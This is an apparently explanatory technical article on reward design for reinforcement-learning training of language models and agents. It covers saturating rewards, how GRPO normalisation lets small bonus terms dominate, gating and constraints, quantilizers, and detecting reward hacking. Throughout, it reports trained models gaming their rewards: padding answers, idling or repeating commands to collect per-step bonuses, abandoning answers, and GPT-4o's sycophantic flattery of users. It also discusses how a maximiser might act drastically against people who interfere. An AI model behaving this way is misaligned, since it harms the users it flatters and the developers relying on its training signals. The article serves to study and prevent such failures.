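Training on the raw score ruined the model. When asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, a policy from a related run on another dataset praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length but gave no price. ODIN, which was designed to keep length out of the reward, produced the longest answers.

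Clipping failed even though it limits every reward, possibly because its limits follow the running mean and so rise with the policy's scores. In a separate test with fixed ceilings, lowering the ceiling reduced reward hacking, as did raising the KL penalty. When training with the three best methods ran twice as long, the win rates of WARM and the rescaled score declined, while PAR's stayed high.

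Results varied more on other models. With PPO, training on the raw score eventually drove Gemma2-9B's win rate to zero, and Llama-3.1-8B's also collapsed. PAR prevented both failures. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse under either reward. PAR helped less with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Llama's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw score, and it still declined with PAR, but ended near 0.62. Qwen's win rate ended slightly higher with the raw score (0.84) than with PAR (0.81).

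Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR helps mainly by steadying the critic, the network PPO uses to estimate future returns (GRPO has no critic). They also report that PAR barely improves the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that training keeps producing good checkpoints for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment.

### What saturation costs

A saturating reward gives good answers nearly equal rewards. Under PAR, the rewards of two answers with leads of 0 and 2 points differ by 0.38, but those of two answers with leads of 4 and 6 differ by only 0.016. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that such small differences slow training even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the rewards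 among the answers that the policy is likely to give. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. A less accurate reward model can train a policy faster if it spreads its scores more widely.

GRPO partly undoes this flattening because it divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers, which enlarges small differences, as it did with Rahman and colleagues' averaged step scores. This may be another reason PAR had less effect with GRPO.

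The lost distinctions matter only if they were right. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the reward model's preferences tracked an outside judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, a lead of 1.4 points, and were less reliable above that. Much of what is lost by flattening the scores there was therefore wrong anyway. However, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the reward model's accuracy among the best answers determines the final result. A ceiling can stop a policy from optimizing for wrong distinctions between good answers, but it doesn't make the reward model better at telling which of them is best.

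In some tasks, extreme reward values reflect real outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, for which large gains and losses are normal. With a bounded reward, the agent would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

A designer can choose where the curve flattens. PAR is flat at both ends, so a policy whose answers are far worse than the reference also learns little from small improvements. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) keeps the slope close to 1 well below a target score and flattens the curve only as the score passes the target. It sets the target and the range of scores over which the curve bends from the scores of real examples that have the desired quality.

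All of these curves preserve the order of scores, so a reward model that scores a padded answer above a better short one still does so after the sigmoid. Fein and colleagues make this objection to bounded transformations, which act on all scores alike and can't remove an individual false feature. Their method finds the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long correct answers from short ones, and removes it. This narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers without lowering accuracy, but it worked poorly for more complex biases such as flattery.

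A bounded reward can still favour longer answers. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, so its total can't exceed the sum of the weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined almost 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6 percent of these criteria to meeting 42.5 percent, while the share of criteria about avoiding something that they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers also became longer and made more incorrect claims, although the study doesn't establish that the rubrics caused this.

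A ceiling on the reward works only if the penalty for drifting from the starting model is also large enough. Suppose an output that the starting model produces one time in a million scores 1 and every other output scores 0. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty produces that output 0.015 percent of the time when the penalty's weight, β, is 0.2, 2.2 percent when β is 0.1 and 99.8 percent when β is 0.05. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that reshaping a reward isn't enough under very aggressive optimisation, and that developers should combine it with limits on how far the policy moves. Fu and colleagues used a β of only 0.005 in their main comparison, so the short training, as well as the ceiling, probably contributed to PAR's success there.

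### How far to optimise

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured how a policy's real quality changes as the policy moves away from its starting model. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons it had labelled, then optimised against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

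The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta' d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta' \ln d)$$

where α and β′ are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β′), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. A KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, without giving a better gold score at any given distance, though this may depend on the training settings.

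These falls don't require heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error and usefulness were dependent, in that the features that earned undeserved reward also made answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in models trained directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

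The 2022 curves left open how the safe distance depends on the amount of comparison data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the real gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With a smaller budget, training misses available gains, while with a larger one it risks optimising the proxy's errors. More data raises the limit slowly; with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37 percent.

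Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gain depends on the amount of data, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gain, compared with 99.0 percent for ln M, 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. The √(ln M) curve fit clearly better than the ln M curve only for the larger proxies.

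The derivation assumes that true rewards follow a normal distribution, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. A developer can use the formula to work out how the KL budget should grow with the amount of data, but finding the constants still requires measuring real quality as training moves away from the starting model.

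## Combining the terms so that the goal stays in charge

Training can drift away from the goal even when every reward term has a ceiling and the goal's term outweighs the rest. Training algorithms learn from differences in reward between attempts. Once nearly every attempt earns the full reward for the goal, the attempts differ mainly in the smaller terms, so those terms largely determine what the system learns next.

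The effect is easiest to see in GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. It turns each answer's reward into an advantage, which sets how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here r̄ is the mean reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a tidy layout adds 0.01. The model writes eight answers, all correct, and four of them are tidy. The mean is 1.005 and σ is 0.005, so the tidy answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Without the bonus, all eight rewards would be equal, and *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) notes that such a group contributes nothing to the update. If instead four of the answers are wrong and two of the four correct ones are tidy, σ is about 0.5, and the bonus shifts an answer's advantage by only about 0.02.

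Making the bonus smaller doesn't help. Gwak and Ritter (2026) prove in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* that when a whole group earns the same main reward, the bonus's weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the normalized reward and cancels. A bonus of 0.0001 therefore has almost the same effect as one of 0.01. The weight stops cancelling only when the bonus is about as small as the constant, often a millionth, that the software adds to the standard deviation σ to avoid dividing by zero.

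The bonus's remaining influence on training can be useful. Gwak and Ritter gave a small bonus for a particular pattern of confidence in the model's reasoning, and average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by about 2 points. The risk is that training increases the bonus while making the model worse at the intended goal.

The courier's rewards have the same ratio, with 100 for delivery and 1 for a step of waiting. Suppose that in each group of eight attempts, four couriers leave in good time and always deliver, while four wait one step longer and sometimes miss the deadline. The extra step raises the average return only if it causes fewer than one missed delivery in 100. Under GRPO, however, the extra step has the higher average advantage until it causes about one missed delivery in four. This is because the average advantage of the couriers that wait is 2 points higher than that of the others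 when all eight deliver, but only about 0.7 lower when one courier misses the deadline.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a similar distortion in models that can decline to answer. A designer can set a penalty for wrong answers so that the model answers only when it is confident enough. But if few responses in a group give an answer, dividing by σ makes the effective penalty 1, whatever the designer chose, and the model learns to answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

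### When every attempt fails

If a bonus makes a successful system worse, failures reappear in its groups and the goal's reward regains its influence. If a system is already failing at everything, the bonus can't add new failures, so the goal's reward doesn't regain influence this way.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks with up to 50 steps per episode. Completing a task gave a reward of 10. To provide feedback along the way, Wang had the agent predict its next observation and rewarded it at each step with 0.1 times the change in its prediction score. The changes cancel over an episode, so this term can add at most 0.1 to the return, a hundredth of the reward for success, and would easily have passed a check against a ceiling table.

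Every run that kept this bonus and the usual division by σ collapsed. The agents drifted towards situations they could predict, stayed there until time ran out, and completed no tasks. Early in training, many groups contained only failures, so the prediction bonus accounted for most of the differences in reward between attempts. Dividing by σ amplified those differences, which pushed the agents towards predictable situations. Their success rate then fell, which produced more groups of failures. Success still ended at about 1 percent when the bonus's weight was cut from 0.1 to 0.01.

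The software made the problem worse by treating every step as a separate sample. It therefore applied the division to the changes at single steps, which kept fluctuating, rather than to the episode totals, in which those changes cancel.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Success late in training |
|---|---|
| No bonus, usual division | 49.5% |
| Bonus, usual division | 1.0% |
| Bonus, no division | 51.6% |
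| No bonus, no division | 52.6% |
| Bonus, groups of failures left out | 39.6% |
| Bonus, each term divided by its own spread | 31.2% |

Most of these figures come from a single training run, so the small differences among the best three mean little. The collapse is far too large to be noise, and it also occurred in models of two other sizes. Removing the division from the start of training prevented the collapse, but when Wang removed it from a model that had already collapsed, the model did not recover.

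### Removing or splitting the division

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by σ. They argued that dividing by σ gives too much weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact weight for large groups. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, GRPO gives a small improvement on that question a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.99. In Dr. GRPO, the weight is always 1.

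The table shows both methods applied to the groups with tidy answers. It also shows a method that normalises each term separately and then weights the bonus by 0.01.

| Group | Answer | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight correct, four tidy | Tidy | +1.00 | +0.005 | +0.01 |
| | Untidy | −1.00 | −0.005 | −0.01 |
| Four correct, two of them tidy | Correct and tidy | +1.01 | +0.508 | +1.017 |
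| | Correct and untidy | +0.99 | +0.498 | +0.994 |
| | Wrong | −1.00 | −0.503 | −1.006 |

Dr. GRPO still favours tidy answers when all eight are correct, but only about a hundredth as strongly as it favours correct answers in the mixed group. The designer's weights therefore once again set the relative strength of the reward terms. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also removes the division to preserve its designed rewards, and reports no clear effect on answer accuracy. Doubling the group from 8 answers to 16 while keeping the division did not solve the problem.

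Restoring the designer's weights helps only if those weights are good. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. A correct format received a reward of 1, while the reward for the call itself ranged from −3 to 3. After training with GRPO, 76.3 percent of the model's outputs had the correct format. When GRPO was used without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, none did, probably because the format reward was too small relative to the other reward to have much influence.

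GDPO normalises each reward term separately, dividing it by its own spread within the group. It then applies the weights, adds the results and rescales the total across the whole training batch. Models trained with GDPO produced the correct format 80.7 percent of the time and made more accurate tool calls than models trained with GRPO.

Where the designer puts the weight matters. If the code gives a bonus of 0.01 and leaves its GDPO weight at 1, the normalisation cancels the effect of making the bonus small. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and two of the correct ones and two of the wrong ones are tidy. A wrong but tidy answer then gets the same advantage as a correct but untidy one. Rescaling across the batch can also bring the problem back late in training. If every answer in the batch is correct, the only differences left are the ±0.01 from the bonus, which the rescaling turns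 into ±1.

Other methods adjust the weights during training. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) observe that a term near its maximum still varies a little by chance, and that this noise can hide a real improvement in another term. In one of their examples, an answer earns 0.04 on a term that the model is only beginning to learn. Random differences of 0.03 in another, nearly perfect term cancel this gain, so the improved answer gets an advantage of 0, while an answer that scored higher only by chance gets 1.63. SAW gives more weight to terms that still vary a lot relative to their mean. It raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on tool calls from 32.6 to 33.5 percent with GRPO, and by less with GDPO.

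*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces a term's weight as its average reward approaches its upper bound. In the simplest version, a term at 90 percent of its range keeps a tenth of its weight. Models trained this way were more accurate than those trained with GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, where the easier terms, such as length, approached their upper bounds first.

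This rule makes matters worse if the goal term nears its maximum before the other terms do. Once the courier delivers 99 percent of its parcels, the delivery term keeps only 1 percent of its weight, while a waiting bonus at half its maximum keeps 50 percent. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that the system will retain what it has already mastered. A designer who uses such a rule should exempt the intended objective from it.

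### A bounded goal can always become more certain

Even a system with only one reward term, and a low cap on it, may have no reason to stop, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose an AI system has the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it can raise the expected value of its goal a little by counting again, and then by building better instruments to count with. The cap on the reward doesn't limit the resources the system spends on these checks.

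For a courier with no bonus, the expected return is 100 times the probability of delivery. Raising that probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds only 0.09, but a maximiser takes any gain that carries no penalty. It might carry a spare parcel, check the address a hundred times or block the road to other traffic. A smooth ceiling such as a sigmoid shrinks the gain without removing it. A penalty of 0.1 per step would stop the repeated checks, but it wouldn't stop the courier from blocking the road unless that took extra steps.

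The argument is about an ideal maximiser, and a trained policy may never discover such precautions. But GRPO gives a stronger incentive to find them than the raw reward suggests. GRPO's weight on a further improvement is about 32 at a success rate of 99.9 percent, compared with 2 at 50 percent.

One response is satisficing, where the system accepts any plan that is good enough. A satisficing courier might accept any plan with an expected return of at least 95. Delivering at once passes, so the courier doesn't need to pursue the last fraction of a percent. But the system can choose any acceptable plan, including the most extreme one if its search finds that first. With a bonus of 1 per step and a cap of 200 steps, standing still returns 200 and also passes. Even a modest target can give the system a reason to take drastic steps, for instance against people who might interfere.

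*Aspiration Based Non Maximizing AI Agent Designs* takes the objection to maximising further. It expresses doubt that any objective function could make a highly capable system behave morally, and explores designs with no utility function.

Quantilizing, which Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits the choice in another way. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem using a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those people take, ranks them by expected return, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The probability that it takes any given action is therefore at most 1/q times that action's probability in the starting distribution.

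Suppose one human courier in 1,000 stands at the waypoint until time runs out, and the rest deliver at once. A maximiser trained with the bonus of 1 always stands still. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 stands still on 1 percent of its trips, 10 times the human rate. Best-of-n sampling gives the same kind of guarantee, since keeping the best of 10 answers makes any answer at most 10 times as likely.

The protection works only if bad actions are rare in the starting distribution. If one courier in ten stood still, the same quantilizer would always stand still. The guarantee also weakens quickly when the system quantilizes each step separately instead of choosing a whole plan. With q = 0.5, a sequence of 50 steps can become up to 2⁵⁰ times as likely as it was in the starting distribution. The system acts like a maximiser again if q is low, and does little better than the people whose actions it started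 from if q is high. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy have since proved that a limit on capability can make a flawed proxy useful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, first give conditions under which a very capable system that maximises a proxy does worse than one that acts with no information at all. To avoid this, the proxy would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants. They then limit the system by having it maximise

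$$\lambda \times \text{expected proxy reward} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

where P is the system's distribution over policies and P₀ is a uniform choice among the best policies available without information. A small λ keeps the system close to P₀. However little information the proxy may contain, there is some proxy and some λ with which the system does better than P₀. The only further condition is that some of the policies in P₀ may really be better than others.

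Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. Under the law, a useful setting exists, though not necessarily for the proxy a designer already has, and the law doesn't provide a way to find λ. They point out that developers already limit systems this way when they keep a model close to its starting version or stop training early. Either limit also reduces how much good the system can do.

### Four ways to combine the terms

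Suppose the designer wants to keep a waypoint bonus. The courier has 200 steps, and if it sets off, it delivers with probability p. It can't see the clock, so it either sets off at once or never leaves.

| Way of combining | Return for staying | Return for setting off | The courier sets off if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, b = 1 | 200 | 100p | never |
| Weight set from the ceiling, b = 0.4 | 80 | 100p | p is above 0.8 |
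| Bonus only after delivery | 0 | 100p | p is above 0 |
| Strict priority for delivery | no chance of delivery | chance p of delivery | p is above 0 |
| Constraint, with a price μ on delivery | 200 | μp | μ is above 200/p |

A designer who sets the weight from the ceiling has to allow for failed attempts. A bonus of 0.4 is safe for a courier that nearly always succeeds, but a courier that succeeds on only 30 percent of its trips earns more by staying. For that courier to set off, b has to be below 0.15. So the designer should compare the bonus's ceiling with the reward the system can expect early in training, when it often fails, and not just with the full reward for the goal.

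Adjusting weights also works poorly when one reward term is much easier to earn than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. On AIME problems, accuracy with GDPO rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, and the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. The untrained model had scored 55.4 percent, with 85.6 percent of its answers over the limit. Under this condition, smaller weights also had a more predictable effect.

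A condition of this kind removes the reward for giving up but not the reward for delay, and it gives no feedback until the system succeeds. A courier that can see the clock and is certain to deliver still does best to wait 149 steps first. The same is true of every other row in the table, since a parcel delivered at the last moment counts as delivered. To stop the waiting, the designer has to change the bonus itself, for example by giving it only once.

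Under strict priority, the system compares chances of delivery first and uses the bonus only to break ties, so the courier never risks the parcel for a larger bonus. If one trip in 20 runs 10 steps late, the courier leaves 10 steps earlier instead of accepting the occasional lost parcel.

An ordinary weighted sum can imitate strict priority only if the bonus is tiny. If a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of delivery must outweigh 149 steps of waiting, b has to be below 0.0007, and GRPO's normalization would undo the effect of such a small weight whenever every attempt in the group delivers. Strict priority also has the weakness that Bostrom described, because even a slightly higher chance of delivery outweighs everything else. A tolerance helps, for example by treating all plans with at least a 99 percent chance of delivery as equal on delivery.

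A constraint states the tolerance directly. The designer sets a target, such as 95 percent of parcels delivered, and gives delivery a price μ in place of its fixed reward. After each round of training, the code adjusts the price:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \mu + \eta\,(0.95 - \text{share delivered})\bigr)$$

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the courier stands still, the price rises until delivering pays more. The designer doesn't need to guess the right weight in advance, but has to choose a target that the courier can reach. If only 90 percent of trips can succeed, the price keeps rising forever.

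The courier also has no reason to do better than the target. If one trip in 20 is slow, leaving at the last moment delivers exactly 95 percent of the parcels, which meets a 95 percent target despite the lost ones. At a target of 99 percent, the weight on delivery has to rise above 200 before leaving 10 steps earlier increases the courier's total reward. The courier then delivers every parcel, the weight falls again, and training may alternate between the two departure times.

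### A gate in a software-repair task

*Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared adding reward terms together with gating them, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that repaired software. The model had up to 15 turns to inspect and edit a program before submitting its changes, which ended the episode. It earned 10 if the changes passed the tests and 0 if they failed. It lost 1 for submitting without changing anything and 2 for not submitting at all. On every turn, it could also earn up to 0.4 for a well-formed command, a successful tool call and the choice of tool.

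These numbers create the same conflict as the waypoint. A model that uses all 15 turns and never submits can collect 6 and lose 2, for a return of 4. A model that submits a failed repair before turn 10 earns less than that. A successful repair would earn more than either, but the model almost never produced one.

With the gate, the rewards for single turns counted only if the model submitted a change. Sun and colleagues tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and averaged the results over three runs.

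| Training | Submitted | Changed the program before submitting | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Plain sum, 100 training steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gate, 75 training steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gate, 100 training steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

When the terms were simply added, the total reward rose throughout training while the outcome reward fell. The model often repeated a text-search command until its turns ran out. The gate stopped the collapse, and the model learned to submit, which was the easiest part of what the gate required, but it did not learn to solve more problems. Submissions also declined between steps 75 and 100.

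Sun and colleagues also varied what the gate required. When they effectively removed it, both submissions and changes to the program fell to zero after 75 steps. When they opened it only for solved problems, the model improved more slowly than when the gate required only a submission, because it hardly ever earned the smaller rewards. Gating on the real goal is safest, but the system gets little feedback until it can sometimes reach that goal. An easier gate provides feedback sooner, but its requirement has to move closer to the goal as the system improves.

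### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Adding a reward term can weaken the existing ones even if their weights stay the same. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

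OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this reward and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

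The problem was a shift in the balance between reward terms. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model could collect the new reward repeatedly within a conversation, so limiting how many times it could do so would not have helped. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the reward weights, so outsiders cannot work out how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes.

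Suppose a designer using group-relative training adds a reward term that varies half as much as the main term and independently of it. The standard deviation of the total reward, σ, rises by about 12 percent. Because each advantage is divided by σ, the main term's contribution to it falls by about 11 percent, even though its weight in the code hasn't changed. A designer who adds a term should therefore retest the whole combination, including the behaviour that the older terms were preventing or limiting.

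## Watching training for signs of crowding out

Total return rises whether a courier is learning to deliver or learning to wait. Suppose the waypoint bonus is still 1, episodes last at most 200 steps, and a courier at first delivers immediately on 90 percent of its trips and stands still on the rest. Training then makes it stand still more often. The last row of the table shows a courier that has learned the best policy under these rewards, which is to wait 149 steps and hand over the parcel on the last step.

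| Courier | Delivery term | Waypoint bonus | Total return | Episode length | Completion | Time to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers on 90% of trips | 90 | 20 | 110 | 66 | 90% | 51 |
| Delivers on 50% of trips | 50 | 100 | 150 | 126 | 50% | 51 |
| Delivers on 10% of trips | 10 | 180 | 190 | 185 | 10% | 51 |
| Always delivers at the deadline | 100 | 149 | 249 | 200 | 100% | 200 |

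The total return rises with every row. Logging the terms separately shows that the bonus causes the increase in the first three rows while the delivery term falls. The designer can detect a courier that stands still from its completion rate, but has to check the time to completion to detect one that delivers at the deadline, because its completion rate looks perfect.

The log should record each reward term before the code clips or normalises it. Time to completion covers only finished episodes, so it can improve because the system no longer completes slow tasks. It is meaningful only alongside the completion rate.

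Repetition is also worth counting. One measure for a courier is the share of steps that lead to a position it has already visited, and one for a language model is the share of five-word phrases that have already appeared in the same answer. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) use a related measure. They model which action normally follows the previous two and flag episodes that the model predicts unusually badly. This method could miss a loop, because "wait" after two other waits may be very easy to predict, so a designer should also flag unusually predictable episodes.

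Finally, the log needs a measure of the intended objective that is not used in the reward and is taken on a fixed set of tasks. For the courier this could be the number of parcels delivered promptly, and for a language model the number of correct answers to problems kept out of training.

### The usual pattern and its innocent causes

When a repeatable reward term crowds out the intended objective, return and episode length usually rise together while task completion stalls or falls. One example is the software-repair model that kept repeating a text search until its turns ran out. But healthy training can produce the same curves.

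| Innocent cause | How to tell |
|---|---|
| Harder tasks have entered training | Completion on a fixed set of tasks holds steady or rises |
| A walking robot stays up longer but can't yet reach the goal | It covers more distance per episode |
| Hard problems need longer solutions | Answers grow mainly on problems the model has newly solved |
| Completion is already near 100 percent | Return rises through a term the designer wants, and time to completion doesn't grow |

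Some failures don't follow the pattern. If a term penalizes every step, episodes get shorter as the system learns to end them without finishing the task. In Boat Race, the loop and the full lap earn the same reward per step, so only the hidden score distinguishes them.

### Failures that start late

A reward can also work well for a long time and then fail abruptly, as PURE did at step 270. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found such jumps when they made agents more capable. In one of their simulations, a policy controlled a car joining a highway. The reward was the average speed of all the cars, while the intended objective was a short average journey. Smaller networks let the car merge, but larger ones kept it stopped on the ramp, which let the more numerous highway cars keep moving fast. A designer who tests a reward only on a small model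 may therefore miss an exploit that a larger one finds.

More recent experiments show when the failure starts within a single training run. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with another language model as the judge. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and also logged the score without the bonus. Each answer could receive the bonus only once, so the model could in principle collect it and still do the task well.

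They date the onset of hacking to the first step at which two smoothed measures both pass a threshold: the average gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers that have the feature. Six of their eight combinations of dataset and feature led to hacking, with onsets from step 68 to step 478. In five of those six, the feature became at least 40 percent more common over the next 100 steps. A pilot run of 100 steps would have reached the onset in only two of the six.

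Data from the first 60 steps gave some warning of which features the model would exploit soonest. For each feature, Wang, Hao and colleagues divided the odds that a good answer had it by the odds that a poor answer had it. Hacking began by step 116 where this ratio was close to 1, but only after step 450 where it was about 0.55. Training makes good answers more common, along with any feature that tends to come with them. Six runs are too few to predict from this ratio when hacking will begin, but a designer could use it to decide which reward terms to watch first.

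### Three tests before a long run

The audit of ceilings requires no training, but it depends on the designer's estimates. Three short experiments can check those estimates, preferably on the most capable model the budget allows.

One test is to **train on the suspect term alone**, with every other reward set to zero, and see what behaviour earns it. A courier trained only on the waypoint bonus stands still, while one trained only on a correct change in potential learns nothing in particular, because every complete run has the same total. The test also checks the ceiling table. If the agent collects more than the table's entry for that term, the entry is wrong, as it would have been for the regenerating shields in StarCraft. Standing still in this test doesn't prove that the full reward will fail, since a humanoid also collects its healthy reward while walking.

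**Double the horizon.** With a cap of 400 steps instead of 200, a retrained courier that delivers at the deadline returns 449 instead of 249. Completion stays at 100 percent. The extra return per extra step is

$$\frac{G_{2N}-G_N}{N} = \frac{449-249}{200} = 1$$

which is exactly the waypoint bonus, so the result also points to the term responsible. If a discount factor sets the horizon, the designer can double 1/(1 − γ) instead, for example by raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995.

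If the cap was simply too short, however, raising it increases completion as well as return. A courier whose address is 90 steps away can't deliver in 80 steps, but with 160 steps it earns the most reward by delivering. In a task with no natural end, such as hopping, return should grow with the horizon, so the designer should compare the distance covered per step.

One way to check for crowding out is to train the same model with and without the term, for the same amount of training, and compare task completion. Comparing a trained model only with its starting point can be misleading. In results from Wang, Hao and colleagues, a model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, rose from 42.8 to 44.4 after training with a bonus for certain words, but the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

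If the completion rate rises when the system is trained without the term, the term was interfering with the task. If it falls, the term was providing useful guidance and needs a safer form. If it doesn't change, the term is unnecessary. When two systems each complete about a quarter of 500 test tasks, a gap below 5 percentage points may be chance, because the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Results also vary between training runs, and the only way to measure that variation is to repeat both runs with other random seeds.

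### Tracking the correlation between proxy and goal

A designer who logs the intended objective can also check how closely the reward tracks it. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, did this while training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded only the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer, so the experiment resembles the test of suspect terms alone. They also logged a "true reward" that had no effect on training: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

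Their metric is the correlation between the two rewards over a moving window of 128 answers:

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(r_{\text{proxy}},\, r_{\text{true}})}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\;\sigma_{\text{true}}}$$

A value of 1 means the rewards rise and fall together, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means worse answers tend to get more reward.

The model largely stopped answering. On 320 test questions, the share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0 to 10.9 percent, and overall accuracy fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent. The correlation stayed near zero throughout and ended at −0.020, which is within the range of about −0.17 to 0.17 that chance alone can easily produce with 128 answers.

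The metric therefore revealed a bad proxy but not the collapse. One of the detectors built by Shihab and colleagues flags a correlation that drops more than 0.5 below an expected value learned early in training. It would probably have missed this failure too, because the correlation was close to zero to begin with.

The average true reward was no better as a warning. Before training, the model answered 50 percent of questions correctly and 40 percent incorrectly, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, it answered about 7.2 percent correctly and 3.7 percent incorrectly, for an average of about 0.035. Because a missing answer counted as 0, the average hardly moved while the share of questions answered fell by 79 percentage points. Completion is therefore worth logging separately, even alongside a measure of quality.

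The correlation would work much better for the courier. If some couriers deliver immediately and get a return of 100, while others stand still and get 200, the correlation between return and delivery is −1, even while 90 percent still deliver. But the correlation is undefined once they all stand still, or all deliver at the deadline, because delivery no longer varies.

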